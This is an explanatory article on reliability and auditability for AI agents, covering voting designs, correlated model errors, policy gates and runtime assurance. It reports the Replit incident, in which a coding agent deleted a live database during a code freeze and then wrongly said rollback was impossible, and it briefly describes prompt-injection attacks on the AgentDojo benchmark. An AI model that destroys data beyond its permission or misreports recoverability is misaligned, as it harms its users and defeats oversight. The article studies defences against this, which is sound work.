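# Auditable Reliability Architectures for AI Systems and How Their Claims Are Independently Verified

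## What a claim of reliable and auditable AI says

An auditable reliability architecture is a set of components that engineers build around an AI model so that the system fails less often, or less badly, than the model would alone, and so that other people can later establish what the system did. Some systems run the model several times and take a vote. Others use ordinary code to enforce written rules on each action the model proposes, or accept an answer only with a formal proof. Many keep a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. The people who build or sell these systems tend to describe them as "99.9% reliable" or "fully auditable". Nobody can test either claim as stated, because each leaves out most of what a tester would need to know.

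### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as generating text. Most agents run in a loop, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a typical one. The model receives standing instructions and a task, then outputs a structured request to use a tool, such as a calendar or an email account. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. The model then requests another tool or writes a final answer.

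An online shop might use such a program to handle its refund requests. This refund agent would deal with 1,000 requests a day and take about 20 steps for each, such as reading the customer's message, finding the order, checking who is asking, comparing the delivery date with the returns policy, calculating the refund, calling the payment system and replying. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a similar agent at an airline might go wrong. Given the same refund request and the same policy five times, the agent approves the refund three times and denies it twice.

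The randomness starts in the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities, so it usually, but not always, picks the most likely one. In a conversation this mostly changes the wording, but in an agent it can change what happens next. The refund agent might search for an order by email address on one run and by order number on another, get two different lists, and go on from there. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, points out that two runs can reach almost the same overall success rate and still have different outcomes on many individual tasks, which the average doesn't show.

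Builders can turn a setting called temperature down to zero, which makes the software take the most likely token every time, but its results can still vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs. In one set of ten evaluations with identical settings and temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the same tasks. Much of the remaining variation comes from the servers. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced it mainly to traffic, according to Willison (2025). A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with demand, which causes tiny rounding differences. Occasionally one of these differences changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks, so the refund agent's decision on a borderline request can depend on how busy the provider is.

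Waiting for a better model may not help the shop much. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability, even as accuracy rose, though models released since may do better. Meanwhile, the shop controls the code around the model, and that code can be deterministic. If the payment system rejects any refund larger than the original purchase, an oversized refund never goes through, whatever the model outputs.

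The structure can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that merge several models' answers, and gives the merging rule its own failure probability. A claim about the whole system has to include that probability.

### Reliability, accuracy and safety

Software engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system does what its specification requires, for a stated unit of work under stated conditions. The specification sets out in writing what counts as correct behaviour and what counts as failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this definition and also defines the operating profile (usually called the "operational profile" in the literature) as the mix of inputs and conditions in real use, with their frequencies. The refund agent's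 profile might be 70% ordinary returns, 20% parcels that never arrived and 10% arguments about damaged goods.

The profile can change the figure a lot even when the model stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work resembled the easier test 80% of the time would get a right answer about 84% of the time. If the work resembled the harder test 80% of the time, that would fall to about 62%. Zhao also cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that appeared, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those helps customers less than fixing one fault that appears every five years, so the number of bugs fixed is also poor evidence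 of reliability.

People usually report average accuracy, the share of test tasks a system gets right. This reflects reliability only if the mix of test tasks matches real use, and it doesn't show how failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time with one that has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task. The shop could learn which requests the first agent fails on and send those to staff, but it couldn't do this with the second because any request might fail.

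Under the classical definition, though, both agents are equally reliable, because they are equally likely to fail on the next random request. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly to capture the difference between the agents, with twelve metrics that range from consistency to the severity of harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean assurance that an agent will stay within intended bounds. It seems clearer to keep "reliability" for the probability that an agent won't fail and treat these other properties as separate aims, but a buyer can't assume that a vendor uses the word this way.

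Researchers also disagree about whether the classical definition fits agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that it presupposes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that agents currently have none of these. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. It may encounter web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and the software and data around it change over time. Zhao accepts most of these difficulties but thinks they make reliability harder to model without changing what the word means, and concedes that a full framework for agents remains to be built. The disagreement matters most for general assistants. The classical definition looks usable for the refund agent, because a refund request has a beginning and an end, the shop has records of thousands of earlier requests, and the returns policy is already written down.

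Safety, unlike reliability, means freedom from intolerable harm. A refund agent that misspells one customer's name in twenty is unreliable if its specification covers names, but the errors are harmless. An agent that handles 99,999 requests correctly and then sends someone's card details to a stranger has a safety problem despite its very low failure rate. Security also differs from reliability, because an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who finds a sentence that makes the agent pay out will send it repeatedly, so its frequency in past requests doesn't predict future losses. Zhao concludes that a low average failure rate can contribute to a safety or security argument but can't replace one.

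### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish accountability, auditing and auditability. The goal is accountability, which means that someone can determine whether the system complied with the rules and, if it didn't, who or what was responsible. Auditing is the work of determining this from whatever evidence exists. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish what it did and whether it complied. The paper divides auditability into five dimensions, from the recovery of individual actions to the integrity of the record.

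Auditability is hard to add after an incident. If the refund agent's log shows a call to the payment system but omits the amount and the name of whoever approved it, an auditor may be unable to recover them. Auditability also doesn't imply good behaviour. A shop could lose money on bad refunds every day and keep perfect records of them, while another shop's agent could work almost perfectly without leaving any evidence that would persuade an outsider.

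The consensus that researchers, AI developers and government bodies drew up in Singapore in 2026 makes auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while the agent is running and afterwards. This means developers should record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, and traces of the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and the firms deploying agents should protect those logs against tampering. The principle does not specify who counts as authorised. If the only authorised parties work for the vendor, a system could satisfy the wording without giving outsiders anything to check.

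### What builders aim for, and where the aims collide

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes coding tools. During a code freeze, when nobody may change anything, the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then reported that a rollback would be impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduces, and announced that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

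A better model might have made this failure rarer. Replit's repair limits the consequences by keeping the agent away from the live database, so it can't delete the database however badly it errs. The agent's own account of whether the data could be recovered was wrong, so anyone investigating such an incident needs records made by other software.

Builders of reliability architectures pursue five aims, with varying emphasis. The first is to make failures rare. The second is to limit the damage from failures that still happen, which can differ greatly between agents with the same accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. The third aim is to get some warning before a failure, so that a doubtful request goes to a person first. The fourth is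 to keep records that let someone reconstruct what happened, and the fifth is to provide evidence that outsiders can check without relying on the vendor's word.

These aims conflict. A log detailed enough to reconstruct every refund contains names, addresses, purchases and anything customers wrote about why they returned an item, which makes it a legal burden for the shop and a target for thieves. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a system collects, keeps and redacts evidence. The shop can keep less data, but a later audit may need the fields it drops.

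Strict blocking makes an agent less useful. An agent that refused every refund would never pay one wrongly, and an agent that passed every request to staff would make almost no mistakes but save no work. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a milder case, in which a software team blocks any code change where its agent reports a bug with more than 85% confidence. The agent's 90% warnings are right only 55% of the time, so dozens of sound changes are blocked. This is partly a failure of the warning signal, because a threshold works well only if the confidence figures are accurate.

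Repeatability can also make a system less useful. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, with the same surrounding software. A builder who chose zero for steadier behaviour would have lost about a third of the successes without reducing the spread between runs. Some work also requires variety. A brainstorming tool, for example, is less useful if it produces the same ideas every time.

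How to settle these conflicts depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether a person reviews the agent's work. The refund agent mostly acts alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts without review.

### The six parts of a testable claim

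A claim that someone could test, and find false, has to fix six things. The right-hand column fills them in for the refund agent.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Exactly what ran | Release 14: model, instructions, tools, permissions and rules |
| Definition of failure | Which outcomes count against the system | Wrong sum paid, invalid refund approved, valid refund denied, identity check skipped |
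| Unit of work | What the tester counts as one | One request, from first message to payment, refusal or handover to staff |
| Operating profile | Which inputs and conditions, how often | The shop's own mix of requests over the past three months |
| Rate | How often the system may fail | Fewer than 1 request in 1,000 |
| Confidence | How strongly the tests support that rate | 95% |

The version has to cover far more than the model's name. Hsu and colleagues include the software around the model and its policy settings, the tool catalogue, the credentials, the hosting environment, the accountable owner and the time at which all this was in force. They include these because a product in a sandbox with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with live ones. A vendor's figure for the product therefore doesn't automatically apply to the shop's installation. A new model,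 an extra tool or a weaker control can void or narrow the claim, and the shop then needs at least some fresh tests.

An AI system's reported reliability depends on what counts as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed, but someone who guessed a reference could exploit the same gap. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the specification, and two testers who classify it differently will report different reliabilities for the same system. The result depends just as much on how testers count requests that the agent hands to staff. If every handover counts as a success, a vendor can improve the figure by handing over more requests. Zhao asks for an explicit rule on handovers and on conversations that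 customers abandon halfway.

The unit of work can change the meaning of a claim by a factor of twenty. Engineers call one unit of work put to a system a demand. If each demand fails with probability θ, and failures are independent, the chance of getting through N demands without a failure is

R(N) = (1 − θ)^N

which is the form that Tunctürk and colleagues use. Now suppose a vendor calls the refund agent "99.9% reliable". If the figure is per request, θ is 0.001 for a whole request, and the shop should expect about 1 failed request among its 1,000 each day. If it is per step, a request succeeds only when all 20 steps do, and 0.999 to the power 20 is about 0.98. That leaves about 20 failed requests a day. To get back to 1 a day, each step would have to succeed about 99.995% of the time.

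The per-step calculation assumes that any failed step spoils the request and that steps fail independently. Neither assumption is quite true. A good architecture catches some bad steps before they do any harm. Failures can also cluster, because one misread message can ruin every step after it. At 0.1% per step, about 20 of the shop's 20,000 daily steps fail either way, but clustered failures affect fewer requests, and in the extreme case all 20 fall on a single request. A per-step figure of 99.9% could therefore mean anything from 20 failed requests a day down to 1 or even fewer, and only counting failed requests can show which. If 99.9% is instead the per-request success rate, the chance of a whole day without a failed request is still only about 37%, by the same formula and again assuming independence.

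A system's failure rate is easy to confuse with the level of confidence in the evidence, since both are percentages. Confidence enters through the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level such as 95%. Zhao describes a hypothetical customer-support service that may go live only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The tests give an estimated rate of 1.8% but an upper bound of 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. It doesn't prove that the true rate is above 2.5% either, and more test conversations might settle the question either way.

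## Designs that repeat the work and take a vote

If a model fails too often, a builder can run it several times on the same question and keep the answer that most runs give. Engineers call this redundancy. It can make a dependable system out of a mediocre model, but only if the runs tend to make different mistakes.

### How MAKER completed a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took redundancy to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave their system, MAKER, the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) moves, and they allowed no errors. Leading models of the time, working alone, usually failed beyond five or six disks.

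MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves and makes a fresh call to the model for each one. The call contains the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and the model returns the next move and the position that results. Software passes that position to the next call. No call needs to include a long history, which helps because models become less reliable as their input grows.

For each move, the software keeps drawing answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the move is settled if the first three answers agree, and otherwise the drawing continues. The software discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and draws another. It doesn't try to repair the formatting because a model that rambles or ignores the format has often made a mistake earlier in its reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly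 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Splitting the task this finely also reduces the computation needed for voting. Votes count together only if they match exactly, and two runs that each plan fifty moves will rarely produce the same sequence, so the computation needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The puzzle suits this treatment unusually well because the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs. With a refund request, the step that calculates the refund may depend on something the customer wrote that an earlier step left out of its summary. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh this loss against the errors a single agent makes as its text accumulates. They measured both on a ledger-reconciliation task and predicted that a chain of fresh agents would overtake a single agent at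 about 10 transactions. The chain won at 20, 50 and 100, but they tested nothing shorter than 20, so the crossover remains unconfirmed. A shop whose requests take about 20 steps can't assume that splitting them up will help.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that one answer to a step is right with probability p and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It contains k more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is the old one multiplied by ((1 − p)/p)^k. This holds for every such sequence, so the right answer wins the step with probability

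1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the steps fail independently, the chance of completing all of them is

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

where p is the chance that a single answer is right, k is the lead that the software requires, and s is the number of steps. The formula requires p to be above one half.

With p = 0.99 and s = 1,048,575, a lead of 3 gives a 34% chance of an error-free task. A lead of 4 raises that to 99% and takes about one more call per step. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of s, so very long tasks look feasible.

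The result changes if even a few steps differ from the others. Suppose that on three of the million steps the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On those steps (1 − p)/p is 1.5, so its powers grow with k instead of shrinking.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes on an ordinary step | Chance of an error-free task | The same, with three bad steps |
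|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 99.99% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10.2 | Over 99.99% | 0.0005% |

Adding votes makes the result more likely to be the model's most frequent answer, which is wrong on these three steps. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the rest are split among different wrong answers, so voting requires only that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

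The same thing could happen to the refund agent, which takes 20,000 steps a day. If each step were right 99% of the time and any wrong step spoiled the request, about 180 of the 1,000 daily requests would fail. Voting with a lead of 3 would cut that to about one failure every seven weeks. But suppose ten requests a day depend on a clause of the returns policy that the model misreads 60% of the time. Voting would then raise the number of wrong answers on those requests from six to almost eight. The shop would also have to hold the vote before the agent takes any action, because three runs that each called the payment system could refund the customer three times.

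### What the million-step run tested

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, after estimating its error rate on a sample of steps. At 1 error per 1,000 steps, the formula gives a 35% chance of success for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. They chose k = 3 and drew the first answer for each step at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

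A check for shared errors found no step that went wrong in both of two separate runs over 10,000 random steps. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since each run would have contained only about ten errors and the check could easily have missed a small class of hard steps.

The full run had some collisions, which are steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about one collision in a million steps. The researchers found many more when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of collisions. This mattered more than the effect on the average error rate, which was small because few answers were long.

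Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. Disk 13 was alone on one peg, and another peg held eleven disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In the wrong answers that the paper reproduces, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two of these answers made the same illegal move but wrote out the resulting position differently, so they were counted as separate candidates. The right answer eventually won, and extra samples drawn afterwards continued to increase its lead. If the model had favoured one of the wrong answers even slightly, a larger k would have made failure more likely.

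The prompt also supplied the strategy, and Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory led the work, confirms that every call received the same one. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could do this perfectly, but say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known procedure, separately from whether they can devise one. Knowing the procedure also gave them the right answer to every step, so they could measure p cheaply in advance. The shop has no such answers for new refund requests. One error-free run is also weak evidence of how often another would succeed.

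### The Six Sigma Agent's claim of 3.4 defects per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to office work, such as checking invoices, routing support tickets and analysing contracts. The name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a job into small actions and collects five answers for each from several cheap models made by different companies. Software converts the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and groups similar ones, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. If the largest group holds at least 60% of the votes, a model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise the system collects four more answers at a time, up to a total of 13.

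The paper reports 3.4 defects per million actions, 14,700 times better than a single cheap model with a 5% error rate. It presents this as an experimental result, but gives neither the number of actions tested nor the number of defects found. According to its appendix, the defect rates follow directly from the binomial formula for the chance that most of n independent votes are wrong:

P(failure) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n for odd n

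Here, unlike in the MAKER formula, p is the error rate of one answer, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n votes are wrong. With five votes and p = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.12%.

For 13 votes, the formula gives about 1 failure per million, not 3.4, which is the threshold the system was supposed to meet. The system also usually takes fewer than 13 votes, because it stops at five when enough of them agree. By the same formula, at least four of the first five votes will be wrong about 30 times per million actions. If those wrong answers match, the system accepts that answer without drawing the other eight votes.

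The reported votes don't fit the formula well either. Patel and colleagues say that about 11% of actions produced a contested vote, such as a 3–2 split. If errors were independent and occurred 5% of the time, only about 2.3% of actions should produce such a split. Some actions were probably much harder than average, but the software may also have counted correct answers as different because they were worded differently.

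All of this assumes independence, which the paper justifies by pointing to different random seeds and temperatures. It then relaxes the assumption. Suppose that with probability ρ all the runs succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. The failure rate becomes

ρp + (1 − ρ) P(failure)

where P(failure) is the binomial figure. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between models from different families at about 0.08. With p = 0.05, the first term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 defects per million, which is more than a thousand times the advertised rate. They nevertheless conclude that the design could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because the expression they print for the highest tolerable correlation is actually one minus that correlation. Solving their own equation for 13 votes gives a limit of about 0.00005.

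The figure of 4,000 isn't exact either, because it depends on how the models share errors. Anchan and Sen show that the average error rate and the correlation between pairs give only a range for the failure rate that remains after unlimited voting. For these values, the range is zero to about 1.8%. A vendor who reports a low correlation between models therefore hasn't yet shown that voting will reach any particular failure rate.

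Patel and colleagues concede that voting can't correct errors that all the models share. In their tests, voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge that none of the models had. Such tasks are common in offices, but the headline figure excludes them.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Designers can use models from different companies to try to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

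Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Votes among better models may therefore be less varied. These results undermine another assumption of the Six Sigma Agent, that wrong answers scatter and cancel out, though they don't show how often two models fail on the same question.

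*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on an actual vote with newer models. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the right answer. Among the models that missed a question, 87% on average chose the same wrong option.

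Shared errors only partly explain why the vote lost to the best model. The vote also gave equal weight to models that scored below 0.6, though it still beat the 15 models' average of about 0.75 by a wide margin. But 15 independent models of that average accuracy would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions, so the shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy considerably. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models the legal sources, not from consensus. That seems right when a builder knows which model is best, but a vote is more useful when the builder doesn't know.

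Tunctürk and colleagues got a result that looks much more favourable. They had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemical substances from saved web pages, ten times per substance. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 90. The majority vote masked 36 of these 37 failures. It still failed once in 90 runs, while GPT-5-mini alone never did, so the vote protected against the weaker models' errors but didn't clearly beat the best model.

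The weaker models never failed together in this test, although independent errors would have produced about three joint failures. This result is also less informative than it sounds, because ten runs on the same substance are not ten separate tests. Of the seven substances with several hazard statements, one accounted for all of Gemini's errors and three for all of Qwen's. If each model's substances were picked at random from the seven, the two sets would have nothing in common more than half the time.

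The only failure of the vote came from the way the software merged the answers. A server error removed Gemini's answer, which left two models that both had to report a statement for it to count, and one of them omitted it. Tunctürk and colleagues include such faults by writing the system's failure rate as

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ

where θ_V is the probability that the merging software fails and Φ is the probability that at least two of the three models do. Extra models can reduce Φ but can't bring the total below θ_V. In their calculations, merging software that failed 5% of the time would wipe out most of the vote's advantage over the middle model. Nor can a vote repair a bad input that all the models share. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, every run will calculate a refund from the wrong price.

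They also allowed for uncertainty about the operating profile. When they assumed that 20% of substances would have a single hazard statement, their estimate for the voting system spanned 2.6 percentage points. Letting that share vary between 5% and 35% widened the span to 3.8 points. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited testing of the models, so more tests would have reduced it more than a better forecast of use.

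### Why voting helps on some tasks and barely changes others

A simple formula shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of extra votes. If N votes have a correlation r between them, they reduce random variation only as much as a smaller number of independent votes would:

effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this approaches 1/r. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) takes the formula from survey research, where it accounts for respondents who resemble each other. The table uses the correlation that Patel and colleagues report and two that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured.

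| Source of the votes | r | 5 votes are worth | 30 votes are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model families, as reported for the Six Sigma Agent | 0.08 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Best mixed team of five models | 0.37 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Repeated runs of one model, on average | 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These figures describe the spread of the votes, so putting them into the binomial formula would not give a valid failure rate, but they show why thirty runs of one model can be worth little more than a single run.

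The correlation in the last row reflects how much the difficulty varies from question to question, not any contact between the runs. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents with 60% accuracy. One might fail on any task, so its r is zero and enough votes would remove nearly all its errors. The other always fails on the same tasks, so its r is 1 and voting changes nothing. The Towers of Hanoi is close to the first case, because nearly every step applies the same simple rule. Questions about law are closer to the second, because a model that has learned a rule wrongly will usually repeat the mistake.

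Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 13 fairly small open models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Going from 2 runs to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. The chance that at least one run was right was 5 to 20 points higher than the accuracy of a single run. Most of these models had to answer before giving any reasons, which made their answers unusually repetitive. Two models that reasoned first gained more from voting, 7.2 and 2.8 points, probably because their errors varied more from run to run. Raising one model's temperature also made its answers more varied, but the added variety was in the wrong answers and the vote didn't improve.

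Mixing models helped. The best team of five scored 83.2%, about 22 points above its members' average, but its strongest member scored 86.8% alone.

Showing each run the others' answers and having it revise its own had a larger effect. On one set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 34% to 62% with five runs. Pairing a run with one other gave almost the same gain as grouping it with 29 others. Much of the gain probably came from reconsidering the answer, which a builder could get from one model with a better prompt.

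Voting is also harder when correct answers can take many forms. Two correct programs can look completely different, so counting identical answers may split the correct votes among many candidates. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples added only 2 percentage points on one programming test and half a point on a test of tool calls. The refund agent's decisions are easier to vote on because "approve, $40" has few variations, but its replies to customers would be almost impossible to vote on.

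The shop can estimate the benefit of voting before paying for it. It could run old requests with known correct outcomes ten times each and find the share for which the most frequent answer is wrong. This is roughly the failure rate that voting would approach. Fortuna and Bertalanič predicted their voting results similarly, with an average error of about half a percentage point. The shop should then compare the vote with its best single model, which may do as well for much less money.

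Disagreement between runs is useful even when the vote adds little accuracy. In one of Patel and colleagues' examples, the models split 3–2 on how severe a security problem was, which prompted a human review. The shop could likewise send any divided vote on a refund to its staff. This would catch many of the requests on which the model's answers vary, but not those on which all the runs misread the policy in the same way, because that vote would be unanimous.

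## Designs that check each action against fixed rules

A policy gate is ordinary code that checks each action a model proposes against written rules before the action runs. It can stop some of the errors that survive a vote, because a shop can write down many of the limits on a refund and check them without a model. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a common form, a separate service that receives each tool call and allows it, denies it, or requires a person's approval.

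### One refund request at the gate

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The refund agent reads the message and looks up the order, and the gate allows both steps because they change nothing. The model then misplaces a decimal point and proposes a refund of $400. The gate checks the proposal against the shop's rules before it reaches the payment system.

| What the gate checks | Where it gets the facts | If the check fails |
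|---|---|---|
| Refund is no larger than the price paid, less earlier refunds | Order database | Block |
| Customer passed the identity check during this request | Identity service | Block |
| Money goes back to the original means of payment | Payment system | Block |
| Refunds on this order total $200 or less | Payment system | Send to staff |

The $400 refund is larger than the price, so the gate blocks it and returns the reason. The model corrects the amount to $40, the new proposal passes all four checks, and the payment goes out. A full refund on a $260 coffee machine would fail only the last check and wait for a member of staff.

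The gate has to take the price from the order database. If it used the price in the model's summary, it would check against the wrong price whenever the model misread it. The staff limit has to apply to the running total, or the agent could refund the coffee machine in two halves without anyone reviewing it.

The agent must also have no other route to the payment system, and no way to change a refund after the gate approves it. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives only one trusted program, the executor, access to the tools that act on the outside world. The policy engine ties its approval to a cryptographic code computed from the whole request, including the recipient and the customer's session. The executor recomputes the code before it acts. If the agent gets approval for $40 and then submits $400, the codes differ and the executor refuses. It also refuses approvals that are old or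 already used.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the text the agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of 629 cases against an unprotected agent and in 0.64% against SecureClaw. Without attacks, the unprotected agent completed 70.1% of 97 ordinary tasks and SecureClaw completed 60.8%, or about nine fewer. SecureClaw also keeps sensitive data away from the model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the gate.

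### The same idea in aircraft control

In runtime assurance, a primary controller, which may be a person or complicated software, normally runs the system. A monitor watches it, and a simpler backup takes over when the monitor detects danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

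In one version, the Simplex architecture, control switches entirely from the complex primary controller to a trusted backup. The best-known account is Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which Crenshaw (2008) summarises. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup to guarantee safety. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work doesn't get harder when the primary controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. Similarly, the shop could switch to a new model without checking its price rule again, although it would still need to retest how often the whole agent fails.

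The monitor has to detect trouble while the backup can still do something about it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but no braking will save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The monitor must switch before the system leaves this set. A common method is to shrink the set by a margin:

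margin = fastest possible rate of change × time between checks

The F-16 was falling at more than 900 feet per second. A monitor that ran ten times a second would need a margin of over 90 feet to cover the fall between checks, on top of the height needed to pull up. A monitor that switches too early loses the benefit of the better controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) still treats the switching logic as the part the whole design depends on.

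Simplex also needs a safe fallback, which is much easier to define for an aircraft than for an office agent. A few measurements describe the aircraft's state, and equations predict where it will go. Levelling the wings and climbing is the right response to almost any dive, whatever caused it. No equation predicts what will follow from an email, and a payment goes out all at once, so a monitor can't measure a gradual approach to danger. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes Simplex as a useful model for language-model agents but leaves open how to adapt it to failures caused by faulty reasoning.

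Stopping isn't always safe either. If the refund agent stops, a customer may not get money the shop owes them, which the shop's own specification lists as a failure. Handing the request to staff is a better fallback if they can keep up. Stopping also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, a point *SiLR* (2026) summarizes as "enforcement is not recovery". If the agent promised the customer $400 before the gate blocked the payment, someone still has to correct the promise.

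Some designs pair each action with another that reverses it, a database technique from 1987. *POLAR* (2026) works out the reversing steps in advance so that a reviewer can inspect them before approving the action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that the reversing action has to exist and work. A sent email, for example, can't be unsent. Retrying an action can also cause harm. If a payment system doesn't reply to a refund request, the refund may or may not have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number that the payment system will accept only once.

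### Two ways to write the rules

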